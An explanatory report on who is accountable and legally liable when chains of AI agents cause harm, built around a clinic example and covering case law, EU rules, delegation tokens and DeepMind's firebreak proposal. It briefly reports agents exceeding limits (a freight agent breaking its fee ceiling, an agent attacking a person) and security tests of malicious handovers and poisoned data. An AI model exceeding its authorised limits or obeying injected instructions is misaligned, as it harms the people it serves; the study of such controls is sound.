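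The strongest reason to name one responsible person is that victims need to know whom to turn to. The person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was anonymous, and the clinic's patient should not have to work out which of three companies to ask. Naming someone can also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of people who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went to help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Similarly, someone who knows that nobody else will check the list has more reason to check it.

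The argument against naming a person responsible for agents is that companies may choose whoever is closest at hand and easiest to blame. The Zurich experiment gives a reason to expect this, since players delegated three times as often when doing so could protect them from punishment. A company that fears a scandal has a similar reason to appoint a junior "owner" for its agents. Oexl's results suggest that this could shift the blame even if the owner has almost no power.

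Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. The victim needs someone to be accountable, but that person need not be at fault. An organisation goes wrong when it treats the name on a form as proof of fault. To do the job, the named person also needs access to the evidence, time to examine it and authority to stop the agents.

By that test, the receptionist is the wrong choice, although her name is on the approval. The clinic could name a doctor who can read the records and halt the rescheduling, and the booking company could name someone with authority over its choice of triage agent. The patient would still have one contact at the clinic, who would have to get answers from the booking company. The doctor and the person named by the booking company should know about their roles before the job starts, while they can still refuse or ask for the access they need.

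## Who is legally liable for what a chain of agents does?

Courts can hold only people and organisations liable, so the injured patient must claim against the companies that made or used the agents, or against their staff. If someone at the clinic was careless, the clinic will probably have to pay. If everyone took reasonable care, the patient's best chance in the European Union is to claim that the software was defective, which does not require proof of fault. Elsewhere, the patient may get nothing.

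### Blaming the AI is a poor defence

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a single chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, although the airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages because the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

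The ruling does not bind other courts, but some legislatures have since adopted the same principle. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

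AB 316 covers every company in a chain like the clinic's, but it removes only one defence. A defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault. In California, the booking company could therefore blame the triage company but not the triage agent.

### Five possible defendants

The patient could bring a claim against any of the five parties below. In each case, the patient must also show that the delay caused the harm.

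| Defendant | Main legal route | What the patient must prove | Where proof is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Negligence, by the clinic itself or its staff | Someone took less care than they reasonably should have | Nobody was careless in the careful version |
| Receptionist | Negligence | She did worse than a competent receptionist would have | She had no medical training and no reason to doubt the list |
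| Booking company | Product liability | Its software was defective | A misunderstanding between two agents may not count as a defect |
| Triage company | Product liability, as the maker of a component | Its agent was defective | The agent correctly applied the definition it received |
| Model developer | Product liability, as the maker of a component | The model itself was defective | The fault may lie in the product built on the model |

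The patient could also sue the software companies for negligence, but would need to find out what their engineers knew and did. If the patient paid the clinic for treatment, they may have a claim against it for breach of contract too. The patient has no contract with the other companies.

### Negligence and the clinic

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure. In the careless version of the case, the manager ignored a warning about the word "urgent", which is strong evidence of negligence. The clinic would have to pay damages for her mistake, because employers are liable for negligence their staff commit in the course of their work.

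This rule on employers gives patients less protection when an AI agent makes the mistake. If a clerk had carelessly overlooked the patient, the clinic would have been liable however well it had trained and supervised the clerk. But an AI agent is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law. If an agent overlooks the patient, the clinic can argue that it chose and checked the agent with reasonable care. Replacing a clerk with an agent can therefore leave patients less able to hold the clinic liable, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

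English law closes part of this gap. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that schools, hospitals and similar bodies can remain liable for care they hand to contractors. But the contractor must have been negligent, so the patient would have to show that the booking company or the triage company was careless. In the careful version, both had tested their agents thoroughly.

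The clinic's receptionist is in a better legal position than her place in the moral crumple zone suggests. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury left an emergency department after the receptionist told him he might wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He suffered permanent brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable. The court asked what a competent and well-informed receptionist would have told him, a standard about waiting times, not medicine. By that standard, the clinic's receptionist probably did nothing wrong when she approved a list she knew a doctor had sampled. Even if she was careless, the patient would normally claim against her employer, which is more likely to have the money.

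Causation could defeat the claim even if the clinic was clearly careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and reduced his estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because he would probably not have survived long-term even with prompt treatment. The clinic's patient would have the same problem in England if an appointment that week had offered only a 40% chance of avoiding the harm. Better logs would not help, because the question is about the illness. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

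The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the harm, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains. In February 2025, the Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), that October. National law therefore still governs how a patient proves negligence against a clinic.

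### Defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Member states have to bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that come onto the market or into service from that date, and the previous directive, from 1985, continues to apply to older ones.

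This cut-off matters for an agent that the clinic has used for some time. However, an old agent may come under the new rules after a major update, because a substantial software update counts as putting a new product on the market, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The preamble also states that AI systems are software, and that it makes no difference whether a customer installs the software or uses it over the internet.

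A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how connected products could foreseeably affect it, which suits a chain of agents. The booking company could have foreseen that its agent would exchange messages with a triage agent and that the two might define "urgent" differently. The patient could argue that safe scheduling software would check for this. The company might reply that its software did what its manual described. That may not be enough, since under the preamble a company cannot avoid liability just by listing possible side effects.

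The booking company may also be liable for the triage agent. A manufacturer is responsible for a defective component if it integrated the component itself or authorised someone else to do so. In that case, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. But a manufacturer does not authorise a connection merely by making it technically possible. If the scheduling agent found the triage agent on its own through an open protocol, the booking company could argue that it never authorised the connection. The directive does not settle whether an agent's choice counts as its maker's consent.

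In the clinic case, the triage company could rely on the rule that a component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions from that product's manufacturer. The triage agent applied the definition of "urgent" that the scheduling agent had sent it. If a court treats that message as an instruction from the booking company, the booking company, but not the triage company, remains liable. But the drafters may have had in mind specifications that engineers send each other, and a court could decide that a message between two agents does not count as an instruction.

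In the careful version, the manufacturer could try another defence. It can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This is hard to prove, because the test covers everything that was known, not just what the company saw in its own testing. If published research had already described the same kind of error, the defence should fail. Member states can also exclude this defence for certain products. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm.

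Of the three software companies, the model developer is the hardest to hold liable. Its model may count as a component, but the patient would have to show that the model itself was unsafe, which is difficult because the booking company wrote the instructions and chose the task. If the triage agent runs on a free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity, the company that built the model into its product is liable and the model's developer is not.

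### How a patient can prove a defect

The patient doesn't have the logs and would struggle to understand them. Under the European Union directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order a company to disclose its evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective.

Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This could help claimants a great deal when a chain of agents causes harm, because even the best automated methods often fail to find the faulty step. The company can still challenge any of these presumptions.

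The receptionist's click should not reduce what the software companies owe the patient. A manufacturer remains fully liable even when a third party's act contributed to the harm, although it can try to recover money from that party afterwards. A company also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

Outside the European Union, the patient may not have this route. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts there have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to go ahead to the extent that it concerned the app's design.

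Even in the European Union, the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not purely financial losses. The freight agent in the *RAILS* example, which breaks its fee ceiling, would only cost its client money, so the contract would usually decide who bears the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

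### Who pays in the end

The company that compensates the patient can try to recover the money from others in the chain. The clinic might claim against the booking company, which might claim against the triage company, which might claim against the model developer. Each claim depends mainly on the contract between the two companies.

Contracts can stop this process early. Suppose the booking company pays the patient €500,000, and its contract with the triage company caps claims at one year's fees, which are €20,000. The booking company bears the remaining €480,000 itself, even if the triage agent made the mistake. The patient is no worse off, unless the booking company goes bankrupt.

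Standard terms for AI tools tend to push these costs towards the user. For *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), two researchers closely read 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. They found that providers generally give users the rights to what the tools produce and make them responsible for checking it. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to cover the companies' losses from some kinds of claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is more. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over what its tools produce, but not if the customers ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

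Treude concludes that these documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, so they do not really distinguish using a tool from delegating to it. This was reasonable when a programmer read each suggestion before accepting it, but it is harder to justify when an agent starts dozens of subagents that the user never sees. The terms do anticipate such uses, since Anthropic's apply to "actions" such as operating other software.

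The analysis covers what the contracts say, not whether courts would enforce them. Large companies often negotiate their own terms, and the terms for coding tools may differ from those for medical software. Still, a small clinic that accepts standard terms could be agreeing to pay for mistakes it cannot prevent.

### Why the law on human agents fits badly

The common law has long had a rule for agents who pass their tasks on to others. Under § 3.15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, an agent who appoints a subagent needs the principal's authority to do so and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions. If a client hires an estate manager, who then hires a rent collector, the client can hold the manager responsible when the collector loses the rent.

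This rule cannot be applied to each link of the clinic's chain, because it depends on an agent that can owe duties and pay damages. Software is not a legal person, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The manager therefore could not hold her assistant agent responsible for the scheduling agent, or the scheduling agent responsible for the triage agent. Within a product such as Claude Code, an orchestrator and its subagents all run under one user's account, so the user could claim only against the company that supplies the product.

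The rule works better between companies. If the clinic appointed the booking company as its agent, and the booking company appointed the triage company, the booking company would be responsible to the clinic for the triage company's conduct. But many software suppliers are not agents in the legal sense, because they sell a service without agreeing to act on the customer's behalf and under its control. The rule also protects the principal, which here is the clinic, and does not give the patient a claim.

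One American case is testing whether a software supplier can be the legal agent of its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and they rejected him every time. He claims the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to go ahead on the theory that Workday, rather than its software, was the employers' agent because they had delegated to the company their traditional task of rejecting applicants.

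In June 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to split up this group and to reject wider group claims that could include millions of applicants. The hearing on splitting up the group is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

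According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that it only supplies software and did not make the decisions to reject applicants. Workday also points out that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer configures them separately. If the court accepts this argument, applicants may have to sue one by one, which few could afford. The more companies and settings a chain includes, the easier it is for a defendant to argue that every victim's case is different.

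The clinic's patient could not rely directly on *Mobley*, because that case applied American discrimination laws that specifically cover an employer's agents. Its reasoning is still useful, because Lin looked at the task the employers had handed over, and sorting patients by medical urgency is at least as important as sorting job applications.

### Duties under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets safety duties and fines for breaking them, but it does not itself give the patient a right to compensation. It divides most duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. For high-risk systems, providers must manage risks, prepare technical documents and design the system to keep logs. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control and arrange human oversight.

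The clinic is a deployer and the triage company is a provider. The booking company may be both, since it provides one agent and uses another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 30 experts, observes that existing duties are tied to roles that don't neatly fit a whole chain of agents.

The European Union has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives late technical standards as one reason. The new dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025):

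- Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include systems for emergency patient triage, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The triage agent could fall into either group, or neither if it only sorts routine appointments and doesn't count as a medical device. The delay may also make the patient's claim harder to prove. Courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires, but until the AI Act's logging duty applies, the patient needs to find another law that required the triage agent to keep logs.

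### Proposals for reform

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for another European liability law, while centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development too. That would fill a gap, since a manufacturer can escape product liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Recent incidents with agents have drawn attention to harm during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

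Reviving the withdrawn directive would help the patient obtain evidence against the clinic, but the patient would still need to show that someone was at fault. It would therefore do little for the patient in the careful version.

Under strict liability, whoever operates an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if no one proves carelessness or a defect. The patient would be paid in both versions if the delay caused the harm, and the clinic would have a strong reason to choose reliable agents. The main objection is that this could discourage clinics from using agents even when they are safer. Suppose an agent misses one urgent patient in 400 and a clerk misses three in 400, but only one of the clerk's mistakes is careless enough for liability. The clinic would pay for one mistake either way, so it would have no legal reason to prefer the agent, even though the agent would harm fewer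 patients. Lawmakers would also have to decide which of the three operators in the chain should pay.

Compulsory insurance, like that which drivers must buy, would make sure money is available even if the liable company goes bankrupt. Insurers could also charge more for riskier agents. However, car accidents mostly happen independently of each other, whereas thousands of clinics may use agents built on the same model. One bad update could lead to claims from all of them at once. Insurers also set prices from past losses, which are a poor guide when the software changes every few months. They might respond by excluding the failures that patients most need covered.

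The old English law on animals offers a compromise between negligence and strict liability. The keeper of a lion was liable for any injury it caused, however carefully they had caged it. The keeper of a dog was liable without fault only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. An owner whose cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land had to pay for the damage even without such knowledge. If similar rules applied to AI, a company would be strictly liable for harm from its agents' inherently dangerous work, from dangerous behaviour it knew about, and perhaps from agents straying beyond their task.

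This approach suits the clinic's second closure, when everyone knows how the agents went wrong the first time. It helps the first patient less, unless sorting patients by urgency counts as inherently dangerous. It could also reward companies for not investigating their agents' mistakes, because they would be strictly liable only for behavior they knew about. A dog also has one keeper and usually the same temperament from week to week, while the triage company can change its agent overnight without telling the clinic.

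Under all of these proposals, someone still has to identify who should pay when an agent passes work to another company. Liability firebreaks would settle this before the work continues by requiring the agent's operator to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or have the agent stop and ask the principal for new authority.

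## How can authority and liability be passed down a chain traceably?

Software can already pass authority down a chain so that no agent receives more than the previous one had, and a company at the end of the chain can check where the permission came from. Liability is harder to pass down because software cannot pay for anything, so a person or company has to promise to pay. The main agent protocols had no standard place for such a promise when Google DeepMind proposed liability firebreaks in February 2026.

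### How a token enforces attenuation

The easiest way to give an agent authority is to hand it a password. If the clinic's manager did that, every agent that received the password could do anything she can do in the booking system, including cancelling next month's appointments. Attenuation prevents this by letting each agent pass on only part of its own authority.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a digital token that enforces this rule. In the clinic, it would work like this:

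1. The booking system creates a token with a random number n and a signature s₀ = H(K, n). K is a secret key that only the booking system knows, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The manager's software adds a restriction c₁, such as "only appointments in the closed week". It replaces the signature with s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) and passes the token on without s₀.
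3. The assistant adds its own restriction c₂ and replaces the signature with s₂ = H(s₁, c₂).
4. When an agent presents the token, the booking system starts from K, recomputes the signatures and checks that the request meets every restriction.

An agent cannot remove c₁, because it would need s₀ to make a new valid signature and cannot work out s₀ from s₁. It can add a restriction without contacting the booking system, which suits chains that form in seconds.

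Only the booking system can check a macaroon, because checking requires K and anyone with K could forge tokens. A later design, the Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone can use the public key to check a token. When a chain crosses company boundaries, the triage company could therefore confirm that the permission began at the clinic before its agent opened a medical record.

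The table shows how the permissions in the clinic's token might narrow. The assistant has no tool for changing bookings, but it can still pass the permission to the scheduling agent.

| Handover | Restrictions added | What the receiving agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to assistant | Only the closed week's 400 appointments and those patients' records, until Friday | Read the 400 records and move the 400 appointments |
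| Assistant to scheduling agent | New dates within four weeks, and only with the receptionist's approval | Read the 400 records and, once she approves, move appointments to a date within four weeks |
| Scheduling agent to triage agent | Reading only, for one hour | Read the 400 records for an hour |

The booking system would reject any attempt by the triage agent to move an appointment, even one prompted by a malicious instruction hidden in a medical record.

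Under strict attenuation, however, the scheduling agent must hold the right to read medical records in order to pass it on, even though it has no use for the records itself. Macaroons could stop the agent from using that right, because a restriction can require fresh proof from another service. The right to read records could work only with proof that the triage company's agent is using it. The clinic could require a doctor's approval in the same way, instead of the receptionist's.

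### A working version for chains of agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a version of Biscuit for AI agents. Each handover must include a reason, and the first token limits how many handovers can follow (three by default). A token can also carry a spending limit. When the work is done, the last agent can add a signed report of the result and its cost.

Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, such as using an email tool when only searching was allowed, or delegating more times than permitted. The software rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed the extra delegations and the blank reasons. Because the checks follow fixed rules, repeating an attack adds little evidence, so the result is closer to six successes than 600. In ten runs with a real language model on a single machine, creating and checking the tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds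 of a 2.7-second job, too little to justify leaving the checks out for speed.

Each spending limit applies to a single token, and nothing in the token tracks the total across tokens. An agent allowed to spend €50 could give ten subagents €50 each, and all ten tokens would pass verification. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving money against a shared limit before each transaction. This prevents the overspending, but it makes every agent depend on a central record, and a main attraction of these tokens was that agents could delegate without one.

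### Recording who acts for whom

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an app access to their calendar, for example, without sharing a password. An extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token can identify both the person for whom the work is done and the program now doing it, with earlier programs nested inside. By the time the clinic's job reached the triage agent, its token could contain this record:

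- On behalf of: the manager
- Acting now: the triage agent
- Before that: the scheduling agent
- Before that: the assistant

The earlier entries in this chain are weak evidence for an investigator. Under the standard, a service must base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The standard also does not define how to preserve and validate the path, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. According to *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposal for adding signed evidence of each earlier step, a reader has to trust that whoever issued the latest token copied the history faithfully.

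In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, to cover the agent and the terms of the delegation. Their design links three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, which authorises that agent and can include its goal, the limits on its task and an expiry date.

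Describing an agent's limits can prevent dangerous misunderstandings about what it can do. In one example, an agent that can read only text logs into a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the agent's token had shown that it could not process video, the portal could have sent the case to a person for review.

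South and colleagues also propose that an agent receiving a request should send back its precise interpretation of the permission for the user or the delegating agent to approve. This could have saved the clinic's patient, because the scheduling agent would have replied that it could move every appointment except same-day requests, and the manager might have seen that this was not what she meant. But South and colleagues concede that people can miss subtle errors in these interpretations, and that frequent approval requests lead users to approve without reading. They leave the question of how reliably language models interpret permissions to later work.

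### Standards in late 2026

Several people are trying to fill the gaps in token exchange through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The June 2026 draft by Prasad and colleagues, who work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, sets out six ways to record a chain. They differ in whether earlier steps can be verified or are only declared, and in how much of the path a token reveals. How much it reveals matters commercially, because the booking company may not want the clinic to know which triage company it uses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common way to record who is acting for whom across several kinds of token.

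These documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after about six months unless someone renews them. The June draft expires on 17 December 2026, and the April version of McGuinness's draft lapsed on 1 November. Companies can experiment with drafts, but the clinic cannot yet assume that three suppliers will record a chain in the same way. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity among the missing pieces on which other controls depend.

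### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues combine narrowing tokens with contracts that cover the quality of the work and who pays if it goes wrong. Before any handover, the delegator splits the task until an available test or proof can check each part, an approach they call "contract-first decomposition". The parties then agree on what evidence will count as success.

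Part of the clinic's job fits this method well. A simple program can check that each moved appointment has a new date and that no doctor has two patients at once. Sorting by urgency is harder to split. The clinic could automatically check that the triage agent opened all 400 records and that every patient due for a follow-up within seven days kept their appointment. The second check would have caught the patient who needed to be seen within three days, but it would miss a patient whose notes describe worrying symptoms without giving a date.

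Some medical judgement remains however finely the clinic divides the sorting. Zhu and Cai argue that goals such as treating someone fairly cannot generally be reduced to a single test. They recommend using machine checks wherever possible and having an accountable person judge the rest. Tomašev and colleagues also allow the delegator to assign some parts to people. In the clinic, the method is most useful for identifying which part needs a nurse or doctor.

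Once work begins, each agent checks the agent it delegated to. The scheduling agent would check the triage agent's work, sign a report on it and send the report to the manager's assistant with its own results. The assistant would check the scheduling agent's work and whether that agent had properly checked the triage agent, but would not monitor the triage agent itself. The assistant then doesn't have to inspect a company it has no contract with, but this works only if the scheduling agent is good at checking. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify that ability.

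Both sides back their promises with money. The client places the payment in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the work passes its checks. The agent's side also posts a bond, which it can lose. To dispute the result, the client must post a matching bond within a fixed period. A panel of people or AI agents settles disputes that software cannot.

The size of the bond matters a great deal. Suppose a company saves an amount g by skipping part of the work and has a probability p of being caught. If it then loses both the payment and the bond, cheating is unprofitable only if

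p × (payment + bond) > g.

In a sample bid by Tomašev and colleagues, the price is $5 and the bond is 50 cents. If clients catch one cheat in ten, the expected loss from cheating is 55 cents, so a company that saves a dollar by not opening the medical records still profits. To deter it, the payment and bond together would have to exceed $10. If the clinic's patient discovers the harm only after the dispute period ends, the proposal would lower the agent's reputation score but not return the money.

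Liability follows the contracts, and each company claims against the next. No company can escape liability by blaming a subcontractor, but in a long chain the user may still depend on companies they have never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues propose firebreaks to address this.

### A firebreak in the clinic

Suppose the booking company's agent reaches a firebreak just before passing the sorting to the triage agent. The clinic will later pay the injured patient €500,000, and the triage company's liability to the booking company is again capped at €20,000.

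The booking company could accept full liability for everything further down the chain. It would then repay the clinic in full, recover the capped amount and lose the remaining €480,000. If one such job in 10,000 ended this way, this liability would cost the booking company an average of €48 per job. The company could add that to its price, buy insurance or test the triage agent more carefully.

Otherwise, the scheduling agent would have to stop and ask the manager for new authority. If she refused, a nurse could sort the appointments, which would take 20 hours at three minutes per record. If she agreed, the clinic would presumably bear the €500,000, minus whatever it could recover under its contract with the booking company. Tomašev and colleagues do not say who pays after the principal renews the authority, so the companies would need to settle this beforehand.

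The manager would have a chance to prevent the harm if the scheduling agent asked her, "The triage agent will treat only same-day requests as urgent. Is that what you meant?" She would learn nothing about the danger from "May I pass this task to another company?" If agents ask only the vaguer question, a firebreak could shift the loss to the clinic without giving it any more control, and the manager, like the receptionist, would end up in the moral crumple zone.

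Firebreaks also have to be rare, because people who receive too many requests stop examining them, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. They also want stricter firebreaks for tasks that nobody can undo. Company boundaries seem a sensible place to start, because a handover between an orchestrator and subagents operated by the same company does not change who could pay. Jenkins and colleagues call for research into where in a chain the duties to monitor, intervene and compensate should pass to someone else, and a firebreak is one possible answer.

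A firebreak settles who pays among the companies and, like their other contracts, should not reduce the patient's own claims.

### What the agent protocols support

Tomašev and colleagues compared their proposal with several protocols already in use. Agents use Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and data, Agent2Agent (A2A) to exchange tasks, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to spend money. The last column of the table is based on Prakash for MCP and A2A, and on *Provable Authority* for AP2.

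| Protocol | What it supported in February 2026 | What it lacked | Described later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | A common format for using tools, which also makes logging easier | Fine-grained limits, support for long chains and rules on liability | Optional sign-in through OAuth 2.1, with no record of the delegation chain (March) |
| A2A | Profiles of what agents can do, task exchange and status updates | Proof that a completed task was done properly, and a way to agree on scope, price and liability | Support for token exchange, though agents still declared their own identities (March) |
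| AP2 | Signed mandates that let an agent spend up to a limit | Checks on the quality of work, escrow and a way to take money back | Mandates tied to the contents of a transaction, with receipts (October) |

The features in the last column help establish who is acting and what they may buy, but not who pays when the work is bad. They are also useful only if developers turn them on. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of them.

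Payments have attracted the most commercial effort. *Provable Authority* also lists a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and one from Visa that helps merchants identify agents. Tomašev and colleagues think AP2's mandates could support firebreaks because the mandates limit how much an agent can lose. A spending limit works for the freight agent with a fee ceiling, but it doesn't limit the harm when a patient is injured.

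### A valid permission can serve the wrong purpose

*Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no experiments, so the evidence must come from later work. The best results concern permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) presents an authorisation system and proves mathematically that every agent action the system permits traces back to a person's permission through a valid chain of handovers.

That guarantee would have held for the appointment that harmed the clinic's patient. The manager had permission to move the week's appointments, each handover was valid, and the receptionist approved the list. The clinic's tokens had no restriction excluding urgent patients, because the booking system can enforce only restrictions it can check, and its records have no field that reliably shows who needs a doctor that week. Nian and colleagues write that work on authenticated delegation addresses who may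 act, but that tracing who caused an outcome remains largely unsolved.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a system that also tries to check the purpose. Fixed rules enforce six of its seven properties, including that authority never grows. The seventh, that each handover preserves the user's intent, depends on a language model's judgement and is therefore only probabilistic. The model caught 1.7% of malicious handovers at first and 88.3% after training on 190 examples of delegation in government, though careful rewording still lowered its detection rate. The whole system, which also checks permissions and results, caught every attack in a benchmark of 516 scenarios without a false alarm.

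These results are encouraging for security, but the clinic case involved no attacker. The scheduling agent passed on a plausible but wrong definition of "urgent". A model trained to spot malicious handovers may miss this kind of mistake, and the reported figures do not measure how often it would catch one.

### Signed reports can be wrong

A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. The triage agent could sign a statement that it had sorted all 400 appointments by urgency, and the statement would be correct under the definition the agent received. In Prakash's system, an agent's report on its own work counts as "self-reported" unless the delegator or an outside party checks the result and adds another signature. Both checks are optional.

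Delegating agents may also check less than the proposal requires. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested agents on a store of facts that someone had tampered with. In one version of the test, an orchestrator in Claude Code averaged 6.3 tool-use turns when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated the reading, though some of that drop is work that moved to the subagent. Delegation raised the error rate only when the subagent was a weaker model, possibly because the orchestrator lost its usual occasion to check. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search could verify a fact. The study did not directly test whether reduced checking caused the errors, but that explanation fits the case for designing tasks so that checking is easy.

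More detailed reports would help the clinic, but they could expose patients. Jenkins and colleagues note that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate information. In this chain, the triage agent's report would pass through the booking company. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. Such a proof could confirm that the triage agent applied its definition to all 400 records, but it would not reveal that the definition was wrong.

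### Who can afford the promises

When a company posts an agent's bond or accepts liability at a firebreak, it can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. A small triage start-up could accept unlimited liability for thousands of clinics and go bankrupt after the first few claims. Each clinic would need to know who had made the promise and whether they could keep it. Prakash's tokens can show who delegated a task, but they carry no bond or promise to pay, so his tests don't cover this part of the proposal.

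Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users settling for agents that nobody has checked. Most of the expense would probably come from judging the work itself, since the tokens take milliseconds to verify. A large hospital might pay a nurse to spend 20 hours reviewing a list, while a small clinic might rely on a valid signature and hope that the sorting was right.

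One proposal is to guarantee every user a minimum level of reliability and to require checks for tasks such as handling health data or making payments. These checks would also stop companies from winning customers by skipping safety work, but someone would have to pay for them. If the rules required a nurse to review every appointment list, a small clinic would pay about as much as it did before it had agents, and it might reasonably go back to sorting appointments by hand.

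## When is human control over a chain meaningful?

The clinic's manager could give every agent a valid, narrowly limited token and still have little control over what happens to her patients. On the most developed philosophical account, human control is meaningful only if the whole chain responds to the purposes of the people it is supposed to serve, and at least one person understands the chain well enough to answer for what it does. These conditions don't require a person to approve each step, and an approval button alone is not enough to meet either of them.

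### A phrase from the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, but a military doctrine note suggested that an unmanned aircraft could legally attack without a human decision. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that control had to be meaningful and that setting limits for the mission beforehand was not enough. It set out three minimum requirements: operators must have enough information about the target and the likely effects, start the attack by a positive action, and be accountable for the outcome.

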